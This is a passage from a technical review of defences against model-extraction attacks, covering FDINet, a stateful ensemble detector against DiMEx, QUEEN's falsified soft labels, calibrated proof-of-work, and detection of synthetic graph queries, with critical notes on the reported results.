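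FDINet can also look for copiers who split an attack among several accounts. It compares the distances for two suspicious clients and treats them as partners if a statistical test finds no significant difference. In a simulated service with 100 clients, it classified more than 91% of pairs correctly. However, each client had sent 50,000 queries. The test is less reliable with fewer queries, because it then often finds no significant difference between unrelated clients.

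### The detector proposed with DiMEx

Diffusion models can produce realistic images from the first query, which makes them a harder case for a detector that looks for strange inputs. Thesia and Suthar therefore paired DiMEx with a defence that also watches how queries change over time. Their Hybrid Stateful Ensemble makes two checks:

1. Several small models, each trained on part of the target's data, classify the query. If too few agree with the target, the detector flags the query.
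2. If the query passes, the detector looks at the client's recent queries. It represents each by the values in the target's second-to-last layer and calculates the move from each query to the next. It then measures the cosine similarity between consecutive moves, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A high total suggests that the client is searching for something.

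If honest queries are independent, consecutive moves from one query to the next tend to reverse. When one query lies unusually far to the right, the next will probably lie further left. The expected similarity between consecutive moves is therefore about −0.5. Thesia and Suthar expect about 0, as in a random walk, so a steady drift should be easier to spot than their paper suggests.

They tested the defence against DiMEx on CIFAR-10:

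| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy lost by honest users | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | – | 12.4 ms |
| PRADA | 61.2% | 2.1% | 45.1 ms |
| First check only | 55.4% | 0.8% | 13.8 ms |
| Second check only | 41.2% | 0.5% | 12.9 ms |
| Both checks | 21.6% | 1.4% | 14.2 ms |

The two checks together work much better than either alone and add less than two milliseconds. But the paper doesn't define attack success, and the 84.9% figure matches neither of the fidelity scores DiMEx reports for 100,000 queries (83.1% with hard labels and 88.5% with soft ones).

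There is also no false-alarm rate. If a blocked query counts as a wrong answer, a loss of 1.4 points would mean the defence blocks roughly one honest query in 70. The photographs from the car approaching a traffic sign would be a useful test here too, since they change steadily in one direction. The second check also has little to measure when queries don't depend on earlier answers, as with MSA-AD's random exchanges.

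### Altering the answers

An owner can make the answers less useful for training instead of trying to identify copiers with certainty. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does this for targets that return soft labels.

QUEEN maps the target's internal values for the training images onto a plane, where each class forms a cluster. It draws a circle around each cluster's centre, with a radius equal to the average distance of the cluster's training images from that centre. Each query inside the circle covers a small disc around itself, and QUEEN tracks how much of the circle a client's queries have covered. When this share passes a threshold, QUEEN begins to falsify answers for that class.

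The false answer should push the clone in the wrong direction. QUEEN estimates what the clone currently predicts by averaging several models that the owner has trained on parts of the data, and then calculates:

ỹ = 2ŷ′ − ŷ

- ŷ is the target's true soft label.
- ŷ′ is the estimate of the clone's prediction.
- ỹ is the answer that the client receives.

Suppose the target gives a picture probabilities of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, and QUEEN estimates that the clone predicts 0.6 and 0.4. Returning the target's real output would pull the clone's probability for cat up towards 0.7. QUEEN instead returns 0.5 and 0.5, which pulls it down by the same amount. If the formula gives a negative probability, QUEEN searches for valid probabilities that would pull the clone in nearly the same direction.

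This can change the predicted class. If the estimate were 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog, the false answer would be 0.3 for cat and 0.7 for dog, and an honest client would get the wrong class. Chen and colleagues describe the overall loss of accuracy as relatively low. The risk should be greatest for heavy users, whose ordinary queries gradually cover the circles.

For queries outside the circles, QUEEN changes the probabilities but not the predicted class, so a copier who receives only hard labels would notice no difference.

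QUEEN and FDINet rest on nearly opposite assumptions about which queries are dangerous. FDINet treats queries far from typical training images as suspicious, while QUEEN counts queries near the centre, because Chen and colleagues found that central images train a better classifier. The two ideas are compatible, since FDINet measures how unusual a query is and QUEEN is meant to measure how useful it is.

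With hard labels, the owner can alter an answer only by naming a different class. Zhu and colleagues tried this with random noise and report that MSA-AUD's fidelity stayed above 50% for all three types of target at 20% noise. They conclude that noise doesn't reduce the threat.

That conclusion is too strong. If the test used COIL-DEL, as most of their additional experiments did, fidelity without noise was between 66% and 72%. A drop to just above 50% would be a loss of 16 to 22 points, although the clone would still be far better than random guessing among 100 classes. They also don't explain what 20% means for a hard label. If this means the owner changes a fifth of all answers, honest clients would also get much less accurate results, because a target that was right 90% of the time would be right only about 72% of the time.

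### Calibrated proof of work

Dziedzic and colleagues leave every answer correct but make clients work for it. The client must solve a puzzle before receiving the target's prediction, and the puzzle gets harder as the client's queries reveal more than an honest user's normally would:

1. The owner divides the training data among many models, called teachers, and trains each on its own share. There were 250 teachers for MNIST and SVHN and 50 for CIFAR-10.
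2. The teachers vote on each query. If they agree, the query has a low privacy cost, because the answer depends little on any one part of the data. If they disagree, the cost is high.
3. The owner adds the cost to the client's total and compares it with the expected total for an honest client who has sent the same number of queries.
4. The difference, x, sets the time that the puzzle should take, in proportion to 1.0075ˣ. This time doubles whenever x grows by about 93.
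5. The client looks for a string of characters that, when added to a text from the owner, gives a hash (a scrambled, fixed-length string of bits) starting with k zeros. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, but the owner can check the solution with one calculation.

The table shows the total time with the defence as a multiple of the time without it, calculated from the times that Dziedzic and colleagues report:

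| Client | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| MixMatch | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Plain Jacobian, 150 seeds | 1.2 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Knockoff Nets, random choice | 289 | 40 | 161 |
| Truong and colleagues | 19 | 4.8 | 9.2 |

Honest clients wait at most 23% longer. The Knockoff Nets attack on MNIST slows from 74 seconds to almost six hours. Truong and colleagues' method slows by a smaller factor because it starts with far more queries, but it takes longer in total. On CIFAR-10, its time rises from nearly four days to about 34 days.

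The Jacobian attack requires almost no extra work on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, its 10,000 queries even have a lower privacy cost than an honest client's (2,422 compared with 2,576). However, PRADA detected the same kind of attack on MNIST after 120 queries. The perturbed digits are ordinary enough for the teachers to agree on them, but the regular spacing between them reveals the attack. Staying close to real data therefore protects the attacker from the defence based on privacy cost but not from PRADA.

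The defence didn't need to be strict here because the Jacobian clones were poor, with 81.4% accuracy on MNIST and about 30% on the other two datasets. The defence might penalise MSA-AU more heavily than the Jacobian attack, because MSA-AU looks for inputs near the clone's decision boundary, where the teachers may also disagree. This hasn't been tested.

MixMatch sends real images from the target's domain, so the defence can't distinguish it from an honest client and places the same burden on both. The defence therefore protects best against copiers who lack such images. An honest client with unusual images might face as large a burden as Knockoff Nets, which sends photographs of other subjects.

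Detectors can be evaded too, but Juuti and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both estimate that this takes several times as many queries.

### Detecting exchanged and edited graphs

Zhu and colleagues claim that even advanced detectors struggle to tell their synthetic graphs from real ones. The detector they tested was right about 50% to 56% of the time, and guessing would presumably give 50%. With the GCN target, its accuracy was 52.1% for MSA-AU, 52.9% for MSA-AD and 50.3% for MSA-AUD.

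The researchers acknowledge that existing detectors target graphs created from scratch by generative models. These detectors weren't designed to spot a graph with two altered nodes, so their failure here doesn't show that detection is hard. The researchers suggest building detectors around the method the copier uses to make samples. The obvious test would be to train a detector on MSA graphs, and it would need access to node features.

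A detector that is only slightly better than chance on each graph can also become reliable over many queries. Suppose it flags 56% of synthetic graphs and 44% of real ones. Out of 400 queries, it would flag about 224 from a copier and 176 from an honest client, each with a standard deviation of about ten. If it raised an alarm above 200 flags, it would be wrong less than 1% of the time for either client. FDINet relies on the same effect when it judges batches of queries. A detector with 50.3% accuracy would need well over 100,000 queries to reach the same error rate, far more than the attack sends. The calculation also assumes independent errors, which is optimistic when many queries are variants of the same seed.

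Those variants may be a defender's best evidence. After 20 rounds on COIL-DEL, the target has received the 390 seeds and 20 variants of each. Most of MSA-AD's variants probably have the same adjacency matrix as their seed, whereas graphs made from two unrelated pictures would rarely match exactly. An owner who kept a client's past queries could look for 390 groups of 21 graphs with matching structures. MSA-AUD's edge flips would prevent exact matches, but the graphs in each group would still share most of their edges.

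Zhu and colleagues report how well the detector separated synthetic graphs from real ones, but they didn't test for patterns across a client's queries. PRADA's approach could be adapted to look for such patterns, given a suitable measure of distance between graphs. As in the example of the approaching car, though, it could also mistake a legitimate client for an attacker, because a chemist who checks 20 versions of one molecule, changing an atom or two each time, would send much the same pattern of queries.
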